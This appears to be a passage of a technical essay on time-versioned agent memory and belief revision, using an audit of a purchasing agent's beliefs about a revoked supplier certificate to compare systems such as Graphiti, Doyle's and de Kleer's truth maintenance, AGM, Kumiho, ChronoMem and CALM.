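Three operations change the memory. *Assert* records a new belief and removes the period it covers from the valid time of any earlier belief about the same fact, so the memory never holds two values for one moment. *Retract* ends a fact's valid time because the world changed, and keeps the earlier belief as correct for its period. *Correct* is used when the system was wrong. It ends the transaction time of the mistaken version and adds a replacement, but keeps the mistaken version in the database.

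Suppose the registry page of 2 March gave 1 January as the date of issue. On 2 March the agent asserts that the certificate is valid from 1 January onwards. On 10 March it learns that this was wrong for the time since 1 March, and corrects it. The memory then contains three versions:

| Version | Status | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid | [1 January, ∞) | [2 March, 10 March) |
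| B | valid | [1 January, 1 March) | [10 March, ∞) |
| C | revoked | [1 March, ∞) | [10 March, ∞) |

Version B exists because the agent was right about January and February. A correction to the middle of a period, such as a certificate suspended for two weeks and then reinstated, would create three new versions instead of two.

The auditor can now ask separately what the agent's memory held on 5 March and what the status really was that day:

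| Status on | According to the memory on | Snapshot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 5 March | G(5 March, 5 March) | valid (A) |
| 5 March | 15 April | G(5 March, 15 April) | revoked (C) |
| 20 February | 15 April | G(20 February, 15 April) | valid (B) |
| 5 March | 1 March | G(5 March, 1 March) | no entry |

The questions in the first two rows are about the same day and have opposite answers, both of them correct. A store that overwrites can give only the second answer. In Zhang's tests, the systems that kept only the latest state couldn't answer any questions about what was believed before a correction.

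Every write to TGMS also goes through an append-only log, which includes failed attempts. Replaying the log rebuilds exactly the same database, so an auditor can check the tables against the rebuilt copy.

### Why a past version must hide its later end date

Version A's transaction time now has an end date of 10 March. When someone queries the memory as of 5 March, the software has to omit that end date and return the version as still open.

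One reason to leave out the end date is that the answer to a question about the past should stay the same. A colleague who ran the query on 6 March would have got a version with no end date, because the correction hadn't happened yet. If the auditor runs it on 15 April and gets an end date of 10 March, the answer has changed. TGMS computes a digest, a short fingerprint, of every result, and Zhang tested that results for a past date stay identical to the last byte after later corrections. The results would not stay identical if they included the end date.

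The end date also reveals what happened later. Suppose an engineer loads the old checkpoint, gives it the memory of 5 March and checks whether it still pays. If the entry has an end date five days later, the model can guess that the certificate was bad. It might then refuse to pay, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the agent had reason for doubt at the time.

### Zep and Graphiti

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) brought the two kinds of time to agent memory. Zep is a commercial memory service built on Graphiti, an open-source engine that stores knowledge as a graph. People, companies and things are points, and each fact is a line, or "edge", between two of them. Graphiti also keeps the original messages and links every fact to the messages it came from, so the auditor could trace "certificate valid" back to the registry text.

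Graphiti stores each fact as an edge with four dates. `valid_at` and `invalid_at` mark the period when the fact was true, and `created_at` and `expired_at` mark the period when the system accepted it. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related edges. If the model finds a contradiction, Graphiti sets the old edge's `invalid_at` to the date when the new fact became true.

In that last step, Graphiti writes the new end date onto the old edge, whereas TGMS leaves version A's valid time unchanged and writes new versions next to it. After 10 March, Graphiti's edge for "certificate valid" would have a valid time from 1 January to 1 March. An audit that searched for facts true on 5 March, according to the system's records on that day, would then find nothing, because the edge's valid time now ends on 1 March.

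An auditor who knows this can ignore the end date of any edge that expired after the day in question. That works here because the agent originally had no end date for the certificate. But if the registry had given an expiry date of 31 December, the correction would have replaced it with 1 March, and the edge would no longer show that the agent had expected the certificate to last all year.

An early engineering post, Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs*, describes two more changes to old entries. Graphiti rewrote expired facts, so "Maria works as a junior manager" became a sentence saying that she had that job until her promotion. If a user said he had bought a phone in July and later corrected this to August, Graphiti changed the date on the existing edge. Both changes make sense for an assistant that needs to give a coherent account, but for an audit they mix hindsight into the record, much like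 an end date that should have stayed hidden. The original messages still contain the first version, but the sentence that the agent would have found on 5 March is gone. Graphiti may have changed since the post was written.

The result is also hard to predict when a language model detects the contradictions. In *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026), the developer declares in advance which relations can't hold together, such as "holds a valid certificate" and "has had its certificate revoked", and the later document takes precedence. This rule gives the same result every time, which an auditor can verify, but it only catches conflicts the developer has declared, so Rajah also offers detection by a model.

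### What keeping versions costs

The old text takes up almost no space. Its embedding is bigger, but Zep uses embeddings of 1,024 numbers, as do Niksarli and Baheti, and each takes up about four kilobytes at 32-bit precision. A million old versions would need about four gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Model calls are more expensive. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement by Mem0's developers, who compete with Zep, that Zep used over 600,000 tokens to take in a single LoCoMo conversation. Those conversations average 26,000 tokens, according to Chhikara and colleagues. But most of the tokens Zep used went to extracting facts and checking them for contradictions, which a system would have to do even if it deleted the contradicted facts. Mem0 now makes one model call instead of two because it no longer decides what to overwrite.

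Old versions get in the way of searches. Niksarli and Baheti solve this for everyday use with two indexes, one for current versions and one for the full history. To search the past, their software fetches the 100 closest matches from the full history and then removes those that don't fit the requested date. An entry with many revisions can fill most of those 100 places with versions from the wrong period and push out the right answer. Filtering by date before the search would avoid this, but is harder to do quickly.

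Privacy law may be a good reason to delete old beliefs, though none of the points above is. A store that never deletes anything also keeps personal data that a firm has to erase.

### Where versioning fails

A versioned store preserves whatever the model wrote, including its mistakes. If the model turned the registry page into "supplier is safe", the store will show in April, with exact dates, that the agent's memory held that statement on 5 March. The record is accurate, but the auditor can learn little from it about the certificate. Rajah's system rejects statements with vague relations, or with pronouns in place of names, before it writes them. Such checks catch badly formed statements, but they would miss "supplier is safe" because it is well formed. The only real protection is to keep the source document as well, as Zep does.

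Toma and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen. They wrote 30 invented histories in which a fact changes over time, turned them into 147 emails, meeting notes and other documents, and fed these to a memory system with the usual design. They then inspected the store directly instead of questioning the agent. By one count, 71% of the statements it should have contained were missing. By another measure in the same paper, average coverage was about 61%, so the exact loss is unclear, though it is large either way.

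The system chose the right operation in only 20.1% of cases. It altered entries in 22.2% of the cases where it should only have reinforced them, and it missed about a quarter of the changes it should have made. A newer underlying model hardly improved the accuracy of the stored facts. These results come from one system, and the labels are a strict measure, since the stored facts were often partly right even when the label was wrong.

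Using the wrong operation is especially harmful in a store with two kinds of time. Suppose that on 10 March the model retracted the certificate, with that day as the end date, instead of correcting the entry. On 15 April, the memory would show that the certificate had been valid on 5 March, and the auditor would conclude that the payment was in order. The error would not be apparent, because every interval in the database would be consistent.

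Safeguards can also cause errors. The system that Toma and colleagues tested has a rule to stop old documents from overwriting newer knowledge. If a statement is older than the entry's last update, the software changes an "update" into a "reinforce", which adds 0.1 to the entry's confidence score. If the revocation notice were dated 1 March, the day of the revocation, it would count as older than the 2 March registry reading, and the rule would *raise* the confidence score of the entry that lists the certificate as valid.

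The history of a single fact can also be split across several entries. Models choose their own names for attributes, so the same attribute may be recorded as "safety certificate" from one document and "supplier certification" from the next. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, the software created 346 entries for 239 attributes before they added a step to merge duplicates. If the notice of 10 March were filed under a new name, "certificate valid" would remain listed as current, and its history would show no change.

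Transaction time shows when the memory changed, which can be later than when the agent learned something. Mem0, for example, extracts memories in the background while the agent keeps working. An agent could read the notice at 9:00, pay another invoice from the same supplier at 9:05, and not have the revocation in its memory until 9:10. From the store alone, the agent would appear to have made the second payment without knowing about the revocation. Only a log of the context window would show that it had already read the notice.

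Some stores, such as Niksarli and Baheti's, save what the user wrote but not what the agent answered. If the agent wrote "certificate valid, proceeding" on 5 March, a store like this would not contain it. Niksarli and Baheti assume that software can generate the answers again, but Smolin and Wilder's repeated runs suggest that this is optimistic, since the same model reasoned to different probabilities for the same case.

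Even a perfect record of a memory store's contents over time doesn't show what the agent read from it. On the easiest histories in Toma and colleagues' benchmark, the store contained 68% of the right statements, but the agent scored only 51% on questions about them, largely because its searches didn't find the relevant entries.

To close this gap, the software has to log reads as well as writes. TGMS does so for the questions it answers. It saves the result of each step with its digest and notes whether the result was complete. A separate check then compares the final answer with those results. A similar log for the purchasing agent would list the entries its model received before the agent paid, but it would not show which of them the payment depended on.

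## Recording the reasons for a belief

A log of what the agent read before it paid doesn't show which of its beliefs were based on others. Suppose that by 5 March the purchasing agent had inferred two more entries from "certificate valid": "factory is safe" and "supplier may be paid". On 10 March it corrects the certificate entry. The memory store records the date of the correction but doesn't link that entry to the other two, so both stay current. The agent could then pay the supplier again even though its memory lists the certificate as revoked.

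Leftover conclusions like these reduce an agent's accuracy. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected wrong facts in an agent's memory but kept the conclusions it had drawn from them. The agent then answered 90.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the outdated conclusions.

Removing too much is also harmful. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, work through a case with two projects and a joint release that needs both. A notice then invalidates the audit behind one project. On a scale where getting every decision wrong is a loss of 1, an agent that ignores the notice has an expected loss of 1/4. An agent that resets both projects has an expected loss of 1/8, because it may repeat finished work. Only an agent that changes exactly what depended on the audit has no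 loss, and it can do this only if it stored its reasons.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979, Jon Doyle published a design for storing the reasons for beliefs. His truth maintenance system runs alongside a problem solver, a separate program that draws inferences and reports them to the system. According to *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), each possible belief has a node, and each inference becomes a justification for a node. For a justification to hold, the system must believe every node on its "inlist" and none on its "outlist".

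The system labels every node IN or OUT. A node is IN if at least one of its justifications is valid. A justification is valid if every node on its inlist is IN and every node on its outlist is OUT. OUT means only that the system has no valid reason for the belief, not that it believes the opposite. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance", and it is a better description because the system checks whether beliefs have support, not whether they are true.

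In the certificate case, suppose the firm's own inspector had also passed the factory in February:

| Node | What would justify it | 5 March | After 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate revoked | A revocation notice | OUT | IN |
| Certificate valid | Registry entry IN, "certificate revoked" OUT | IN | OUT |
| Supplier may be paid | "Certificate valid" IN, "goods delivered" IN | IN | OUT |
| Factory is safe | "Certificate valid" IN, or "inspection passed" IN | IN | IN |

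When the notice arrives, the problem solver adds a justification for "certificate revoked", which becomes IN. That node is on the outlist of "certificate valid", so "certificate valid" becomes OUT. The system then follows the links and relabels "supplier may be paid". "Factory is safe" loses one justification but keeps the other, so it stays IN.

Doyle's system forbids circular support, so every IN node must trace back to support that doesn't include the node itself. Without this rule, "factory is safe" and "supplier is approved" could each be the only reason for the other, because each label would satisfy the rules when checked on its own. An agent that writes new notes from its old ones could easily create such a loop.

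The system also keeps justifications that are currently invalid. If the certifying body announced on 20 March that the notice was a mistake, "certificate revoked" would become OUT and the labels of 5 March would return, without the problem solver repeating any inference.

The labels describe only the present, though, which is a serious flaw for an auditor. After 10 March nothing shows that "certificate valid" was ever IN. The recorded reason for a belief can also change unnoticed. When a node has several valid justifications, the system picks one as its current support. For "factory is safe" that may have been the certificate on 5 March, but by April it can only be the inspection. An auditor who then asked why the agent had thought the factory safe would be given the inspection, which the agent may not have relied on at the time. De Kleer points out that returning to an earlier state requires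 a saved snapshot of every label and justification.

### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program has to compare incompatible explanations of a fault, but Doyle's system lets it consider only one consistent state at a time. De Kleer's assumption-based system therefore labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, instead of IN or OUT.

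De Kleer's term for a set of assumptions is an "environment". A node *n* holds in an environment *E* if

*E*, *J* ⊢ *n*,

meaning that *n* follows from the assumptions in *E* together with *J*, all the justifications received so far. The node's label lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. An environment that leads to a contradiction is a "nogood", and the system removes it and every larger set containing it from all labels.

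The certificate case needs four assumptions: the registry is right (R), the revocation notice is right (N), the delivery note is right (D) and the inspection was sound (I). R and N can't both be true, so {R, N} is a nogood. On 5 March the agent assumed {R, D, I}, and since 10 March it has assumed {N, D, I}.

| Belief | Label | Under {R, D, I} | Under {N, D, I} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate valid | {R} | holds | doesn't hold |
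| Certificate revoked | {N} | doesn't hold | holds |
| Supplier may be paid | {R, D} | holds | doesn't hold |
| Factory is safe | {R}, {I} | holds | holds |

To check a belief, the software only has to test whether the environment contains one of the sets in the belief's label. The notice adds a node and a nogood but doesn't change the label of "certificate valid". The software can therefore use one graph to answer questions about both dates, and the label of "factory is safe" shows both its supports.

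De Kleer designed his system for exploring alternatives, and it doesn't date anything. To reconstruct past beliefs, the agent's software would have to save the assumptions in force on each day and date each justification. Without those dates, an inference that the agent first drew in April could appear among its beliefs of 5 March, because the system derives everything from the justifications it has now.

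The method can also require a lot of computation. With *n* assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ environments, which is over a billion for 30 assumptions. Labels avoid listing them all, but a label can still grow very large when a belief has many alternative supports.

### What the theory of belief revision leaves out

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the problem from logic. Their theory of 1985, known as AGM after their initials, sets out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set *K* that already contains everything that follows from it, and defines three operations:

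- Expansion, *K* + *A*, adds *A* and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *A*, gives up *A* without adopting its opposite.
- Revision, *K* * *A*, adds *A* and gives up whatever is necessary to stay consistent.

Revision combines the other two:

*K* * *A* = (*K* ÷ ¬*A*) + *A*.

To accept that the certificate was revoked, the agent first gives up the belief that it was not revoked, then adds the belief that it was. It should give up as little as possible.

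The recovery postulate is one attempt to make that precise. If an agent gives up *A* and then accepts it again, it should get back everything it believed before:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *A*) + *A*.

The recovery postulate can require an agent to return to a belief it no longer has any reason to hold. For example, an agent might believe that a supplier has a fire-safety certificate, and therefore that the supplier has some certificate. The agent learns that its source was unreliable and gives up both beliefs. Then the supplier shows the agent an environmental certificate, so the agent again believes that the supplier has some certificate. The recovery postulate now requires the agent to believe in the fire-safety certificate again too. Makinson himself wrote in 1987 that recovery was the only one of the six basic postulates for contraction open to question.

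Doyle's system wouldn't make this mistake, because the fire-safety belief would stay OUT until it had a valid justification. AGM doesn't prevent it, because a belief set contains no reasons.

The belief set contains no history either. Suppose one agent believed the registry on 2 March and read the notice on 10 March, while another had no view about the certificate until it read the notice. Both could now have the same belief set. The revision formula produces a new set from the old one, and nothing in the new set shows what the old one was.

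Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed a related weakness in 1997. Two agents with the same beliefs may reasonably react differently to the same news, because one was almost ready to doubt the registry and the other was not. Darwiche and Pearl therefore applied revision to an "epistemic state" Ψ, which includes a ranking of possible situations by how plausible the agent finds them. Each piece of news changes the ranking, and the new ranking guides the next revision.

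An epistemic state contains more than a belief set, but it still isn't a record. One of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates covers news *B* that contradicts earlier news *A*:

if *B* ⊨ ¬*A*, then Bel((Ψ * *A*) * *B*) = Bel(Ψ * *B*),

where Bel gives the beliefs in a state. If the certifying body announces on 20 March that it never revoked the certificate, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only the announcement. That is sensible for an agent deciding what to do next. But an auditor may want to know that for ten days it believed the notice. Different histories can also lead to the same ranking, so a system that needs its history has to store it separately.

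### Kumiho's versions and proofs

Kumiho, a commercial memory system for agents, stores both the history and the reasons. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, describes it and tries to show that it meets the AGM conditions. Each subject, such as the supplier's certificate, is an "item" with a series of revisions that nobody can alter. A movable tag such as "current" marks the revision in force. The beliefs at time *T* are the contents of every revision that had a tag then:

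*B*(*T*) = ⋃ₜ φ(τ(*t*, *T*)),

where τ(*t*, *T*) is the revision that tag *t* pointed to at time *T*, and φ is that revision's content.

On 10 March, Kumiho would write "revoked" as a new revision, link it to the "valid" revision it replaces, and move the "current" tag to it. Kumiho logs every tag move, so the auditor can look up where "current" pointed on 5 March and find "valid". Other links show what evidence a belief came from and which beliefs depend on it.

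After a correction, Kumiho's impact analysis can follow the links and list "supplier may be paid" as an entry to reconsider. Unlike Doyle's system, which withdraws dependent beliefs, Kumiho keeps the entry current until the agent revises it.

Park claims to prove that Kumiho satisfies five basic AGM postulates for revision and two more for contraction, Relevance and Core-Retainment. The last two require that when the system gives up a belief, it removes others only if they helped to support it. Kumiho deliberately violates the recovery postulate, so adding a belief again doesn't bring back the others stored with it. The old revision stays in the archive, however, and someone can restore it by moving the tag back.

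Two further postulates, about revising by two claims at once, remain unproved. Proving them would require ranking beliefs by how firmly the system holds them. Kumiho could rank beliefs by how recent they are, how many others depend on them or how high their confidence scores are, and Park finds no obvious best choice. Park also compares the chain of revisions to Darwiche and Pearl's framework, but doesn't prove their postulates. The chain is a history of revisions, not a plausibility ranking, though the history is more useful to an auditor.

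The proofs that Park does offer establish less than they seem to. They treat every entry as logically independent, so "certificate valid" and "certificate revoked" don't contradict each other. This makes it easy to prove that the memory stays consistent, but it causes a problem with Vacuity, one of the five postulates, which requires the system to keep all its old beliefs when a new one is compatible with them. Since "revoked" is compatible with "valid" in this logic, Vacuity requires Kumiho to keep both. Kumiho instead drops "valid", as any user would want. To justify that, the logic would need a rule that the two exclude each other, and Park says it can't express such rules.

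The Relevance postulate has a similar gap. If one revision contains several beliefs, contracting one removes them all, and the proof counts storage in the same revision as a form of support. The postulate holds as stated only if each revision contains a single belief, which Kumiho allows but doesn't require.

Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios, which is good evidence that the software does what its definitions require. The tests and proofs don't cover the earlier step, in which a model turns text into entries, so every postulate could hold even if the model filed the revocation under the wrong name.

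### Working out which conclusions survive

An alternative is to store no graph and let the model work out what a correction affects. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, giving ten open-weight models a simple task. Each model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again.

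The models' first answers were all correct. When the withdrawal meant that a different candidate should win, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, their accuracy was only 46.7%. They tended to drop the conclusion along with its first reason, whereas Doyle's system would have found the other justification and left the node IN. Allowing brief reasoning raised accuracy on these cases to 74.5%. For five of the models, instructions to review the remaining evidence raised it by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four datasets.

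These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may well find the task easy. *RECON*, by Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026), is much harder. It contains 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens each, with 1,604 questions in total. A program built each case as a graph of evidence and conclusions, and a language model then turned it into prose. In one of the six tasks, a later event invalidates some evidence, for example when a break in the chain of custody voids a forensic result. The system must decide which conclusions no longer hold and which still have independent support.

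The best system reading the prose got 18.2% of these questions fully right. Models that received the true dependency graph instead got up to 81.8%. The graph also replaced a long story with structured data, so the links don't explain the whole difference. On a measure that gives partial credit, dedicated memory systems scored between 0.49 and 0.71, while models with the whole file in their context scored at most 0.36.

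Across all six tasks, the best result was 22.4% without the graph and 54.6% with it. The tests used models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models would probably score higher. Even with the graph, accuracy on a task that required putting evidence in causal order fell from 100% for chains of three or four steps to 50% for chains of ten. Ordinary software can follow links easily, and a program that did this produced *RECON*'s answer key. An agent's memory should therefore use software to follow links, as Doyle's system did.

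### How many links a repair needs

A full record of what each belief was based on may be unnecessary if the aim is only to correct the memory. Chae and colleagues simulated 50 supply-chain histories, each with 24 facts, six of them wrong at first. As the facts arrived, a model answered yes-or-no questions about them, stored its answers, and used some of them to answer later questions. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. Only about a quarter of the stored answers that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards.

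Another model linked each conclusion to the memories that supported it. When the reasoning was five levels deep, following these links from a corrected fact led to only about half of the conclusions that depended on it. Across all depths, however, the links led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that were now wrong, compared with about two-thirds for the same number of randomly chosen links.

The selected links worked because they nearly always included enough facts to settle the conclusion regardless of the others. The inspection alone is enough to conclude "factory is safe", so losing the certificate can't make that conclusion wrong. When the agent repaired its memory during the run, it redid 44% to 57% fewer conclusions with selected links than with full lineage, with almost the same accuracy.

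A more obvious way to choose links is to keep a fact only if changing it alone would change the conclusion. This fails when more facts support the conclusion than are needed. If a rule requires two of four conditions and three are met, changing any one fact leaves the conclusion the same, so the conclusion gets no links. Links chosen this way reached only 83% to 85% of the wrong conclusions.

The savings depend heavily on such spare support. In a public test where each answer required a chain of lookups, nearly every conclusion that depended on a changed fact had to change too. Asking a model to choose the links also used far more tokens than the shorter repairs saved. One model used about 102,000 tokens per history, while the repairs saved about 2,500 at most.

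An auditor needs more links than the repair software does. Many of the links that the software can do without lead to facts that count against the conclusion. Suppose that on 4 March the agent read about an accident at the factory but still concluded that the factory was safe. The auditor would want to see that report first, even though the repair software can ignore it.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

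Doyle's system uses a justification both to explain a belief and to compute its label. If the justification fails and there is no other, the system drops the belief. De Kleer's design also requires the problem solver to report to the system every inference it makes and any decision it bases on the system's beliefs or their justifications.

A language model doesn't report the computations that lead it to a belief, and the recorded justification is text that it or another model writes. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for agent memories in ordinary language, but it relies on a language model to infer how new evidence relates to each old memory. Tether, the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), uses a model that sees only part of the memory store to extract justifications from conversations.

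Chae and colleagues gave a second model the first model's conclusion and asked what supported it. When the first model had wrongly answered "no", the second linked that answer to the facts that favoured it. This helped the repair, because the software could follow the link from a corrected fact to the wrong answer. It also shows that such a model will find support for whatever conclusion it receives.

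The graph therefore records the reasons a model gave, which are open to the same doubt as reasoning traces. If the purchasing agent cited the certificate but paid for another reason, the graph would contain an exactly dated record of a dependency that never existed.

The opposite error is just as possible. After a reason was withdrawn, the models that Park and colleagues tested often abandoned answers that other evidence still supported. In those cases, a graph listing both the withdrawn reason and the remaining evidence would have wrongly predicted no change, because it would have described what the model ought to believe rather than how it behaved.

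A memory system could reduce the confusion by recording how each link between a belief and a reason was established. The software can log which entries were in the context when the agent formed a belief, and the agent can name its reasons at that moment. An engineer can also rerun the step without one of the entries and see whether the belief changes. This is the closest available equivalent to withdrawing a justification in Doyle's system, but it can miss a reason when another is sufficient by itself. If the certificate and the inspection were each enough to support the belief, removing either one changes nothing, and the engineer has to remove both to find out that the belief depended on them.

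## How well versioned memory answers questions about earlier beliefs

Suppose the purchasing firm has kept every version of its agent's memory, with dates. On 15 April the auditor asks the agent, "What did you have on file about the certificate on 5 March?" The agent has to find the version that was current on 5 March, then answer from it as if the notice of 10 March had never arrived. It can fail at either step even though the record is complete.

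### When the old entry is there but the answer is wrong

*A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) measured this problem in Zep, the memory service that keeps outdated facts next to new ones. The test questions were about either the present or earlier circumstances of people whose lives had changed. On one of the ten user profiles, Zep scored 0.812 for finding the supporting evidence, but the model answered only 42.5% of the questions correctly. A former address and a current one are equally relevant to a question about where someone lives, and the model had to work out which one the question was about.

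When Shi and colleagues added software that labels each retrieved fact as current, historical or part of a change, accuracy rose to 72.5%. Across all ten profiles, it rose from 48% to 72%. The software also affects which facts reach the model, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, tested questions about earlier dates more directly. They generated histories of software projects in which facts changed, such as which database a service used. Of their 512 questions, 93 were about the past. A release of Mem0 that still overwrote old values answered 27 of the 93 correctly, and another 27 of its answers gave a value from after the date in question. Their own system, LEDGER, closes an old entry instead of overwriting it, and answered 69 correctly.

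A model that read the whole history did slightly better, with 74, but these histories averaged only about 1,000 tokens. In a longer simulation, as the history grew to about 4,400 tokens, the same method's accuracy on all kinds of questions fell from 89.4% to 70.5%, while LEDGER's stayed between 85% and 93.3%.

In sixteen of LEDGER's failures, the model that extracts facts had missed the first statement of a fact, so the memory had no entry for the date in question.

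LEDGER also keeps only one kind of time, because it treats the date someone reports a fact as the date the fact became true. It would date the revocation from 10 March, so the auditor could use it to find out what the agent believed on 5 March but not the certificate's real status that day.

*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) gives a better definition of a correct answer about a past date, which is whatever the history up to that date supported. Information that arrived later has the status "not yet". On 5 March the revocation was "not yet" known to the agent, which is different from a fact the agent never learned.

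### ChronoMem's rollback test

One way to keep later information out of an answer is to remove it from the memory before asking. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents made with Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Every time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem adds the change to a log and saves a snapshot of the whole memory. A pointer marks the version in use, and the agent can read only that version. A rollback restores an old snapshot and moves the pointer to it.

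Users don't need to know a version's number. ChronoMem stores a short description of each change, so a user can ask it to go back to the time before the agent heard about the revocation. It ranks the descriptions by the words they share with the request, ranks them again by similarity of meaning, and gives each version *v* the score

RRF(*v*) = 1/(*k*₀ + rank by words) + 1/(*k*₀ + rank by meaning),

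where *k*₀ is usually 60. A version that comes third in both rankings scores 0.0317, slightly more than one that comes first and tenth, at 0.0307. A separate model then reorders the best candidates.

To test this, Su and colleagues gave an agent an entire history, told it to return to an earlier point, and asked it questions as if everything after that point had never happened. They used LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives information in stages. The ranges below cover three models. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

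| What the model had to work with | LoCoMo (F1) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged memory and an instruction to go back | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| The whole history and the same instruction | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Entries found by similarity search, no rollback | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| The restored snapshot | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

Much of the failure in the top row must come from missing information, because the same models did much better when given the whole history, including later events. The low scores therefore don't prove that models can't ignore what they have learned. Similarity search is a fairer comparison, and restoring the snapshot beat it by 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and by 14 to 21 points on MemoryAgentBench.

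Restoring a snapshot helped less when the task was to summarize events up to the chosen point. On LoCoMo, summaries from restored snapshots scored 0.17 to 0.25 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries based on similarity search scored 0.14 to 0.21.

ChronoMem was much worse at choosing the right version. On LoCoMo, it ranked the right version first in 20.5% of cases and in the top five in 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, the results table gives 33.4% and 60.2% for the same measures, although the paper's text gives higher figures.

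Although the version was usually wrong, the answers suffered less than might be expected because most facts in a long conversation never change, so a neighbouring version often contains the same answer. For the same reason, the question-answering scores are a loose test of whether later information stayed out. Su and colleagues describe a check for answers that contain later facts but report no figures from it.

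The low rate of correct choices matters less to an auditor who knows the date. The requests in the test couldn't mention dates or version numbers, but ChronoMem stores a time with every version and can restore a version by its number, so the auditor could look up the last version before the payment and restore it. The auditor would need to search by description only for vaguer questions, such as what the agent believed before it first had doubts about the supplier.

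All three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are small and old. In the tests by Islam and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini read the whole history, including the later values, and still correctly answered 80% of the questions about earlier dates. The results aren't directly comparable because these histories were much shorter than LoCoMo's, but they suggest that a strong current model would gain less from a rollback.

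### What a rollback deletes

ChronoMem keeps a single line of versions. When it restores the version of 5 March, it deletes every later one, including the snapshot of 10 March that shows when the agent learned of the revocation. An auditor should therefore roll back only a copy of the memory.

The log seems to survive the rollback, since it is append-only and nothing in the published rollback procedure removes entries from it. Software could replay the log up to 10 March to rebuild the deleted version. But the procedure doesn't log the rollback, so a replay that continued past that point would bring back changes the agent had undone, and the rebuilt memory would be wrong from then on. The developers could fix this by logging each rollback as an event.

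Saving the whole memory at every write also takes more space than saving only the changes. If an agent writes 1,000 entries one at a time, the snapshots contain about 500,000 entries in total. A rollback affects only the memory, so it doesn't reverse the payment to the supplier.

### CALM's filter for each question

*CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the memory as it is and selects which entries the model may read for each question. Fixed rules compare new entries with old ones and give each conflict a strength between 0 and 1. If the strength is 0.75 or above, the rules usually mark the old entry "superseded" and lower its validity score to 0.15 or less.

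When a question arrives, a search returns 48 candidate entries. If the question is about the present, a filter removes superseded entries, along with archived ones and those whose supporting evidence has failed. If it is about the past, a superseded entry can pass as long as its dates match the period in question. The simpler of CALM's two versions then scores the remaining entries:

score = ¼ × (relevance + validity + fit with the question + (1 − risk)).

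Entries that score at least 0.5 reach the model. The full version replaces this average with a small trained network. Both versions keep rejected entries in the store for later questions.

Li and colleagues took facts that had changed and asked two questions about each, one about the present state and one about an earlier state. They compared CALM with methods that kept and showed every entry, kept only the latest entry, or chose entries by relevance alone. CALM beat the best of these by 3.71 percentage points on questions about the present and by 9.26 on questions about the past.

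They don't give the number of pairs. The gains are consistent with a test of just 54 pairs, where they would amount to two and five questions, so their exact sizes shouldn't carry much weight. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is also small by current standards.

In a separate measurement, the filter blocked 81.3% of misleading entries, but it also blocked 27.9% of useful ones and let through 20% of entries that directly contradicted the right evidence. It still helped when the researchers replaced half of the search results with outdated or contradicted entries. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 72.8% with the filter and from 74% to 57.2% without it.

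But CALM would probably give the auditor the wrong answer. Like Graphiti, it ends a replaced entry on the date the new fact became true, if that date is available. A question about 5 March would no longer match the entry "certificate valid", and the agent would answer "revoked".

CALM's test doesn't expose this because its questions are about which state was *valid* at an earlier time, not what the memory held then. The two differ when the agent learns of a change late, as it did with the revocation.

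### What the standard benchmarks measure

Developers mostly judge memory systems by two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has ten long conversations and 1,986 questions, 321 of them about time. The usual version of LongMemEval has 500 questions, each asked after about 48 chat sessions, and 78 of them concern facts that changed. A system does well on those 78 by giving the new value, so it could get full marks on them even if it had deleted the old one.

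A few newer benchmarks include questions about the past. *DSV-Mem* (2026), which tests memory for professional documents, has 100 questions about past states, such as which budget a client had approved just before a revision, and 100 about current states. Shi and colleagues' benchmark also includes questions about earlier states. But most benchmarks reward the latest value, so developers have little reason to make systems that can recall earlier ones.

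Models can get even the latest value of a fact wrong. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 LongMemEval questions together with all the sessions needed to answer them. It failed 36, and judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of these it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. In one case, a user had mentioned a large aquarium many times, a second one more briefly, and a small one set up for a friend's child only once. When asked how many tanks there were, including the one for the child, the model answered two instead of three.

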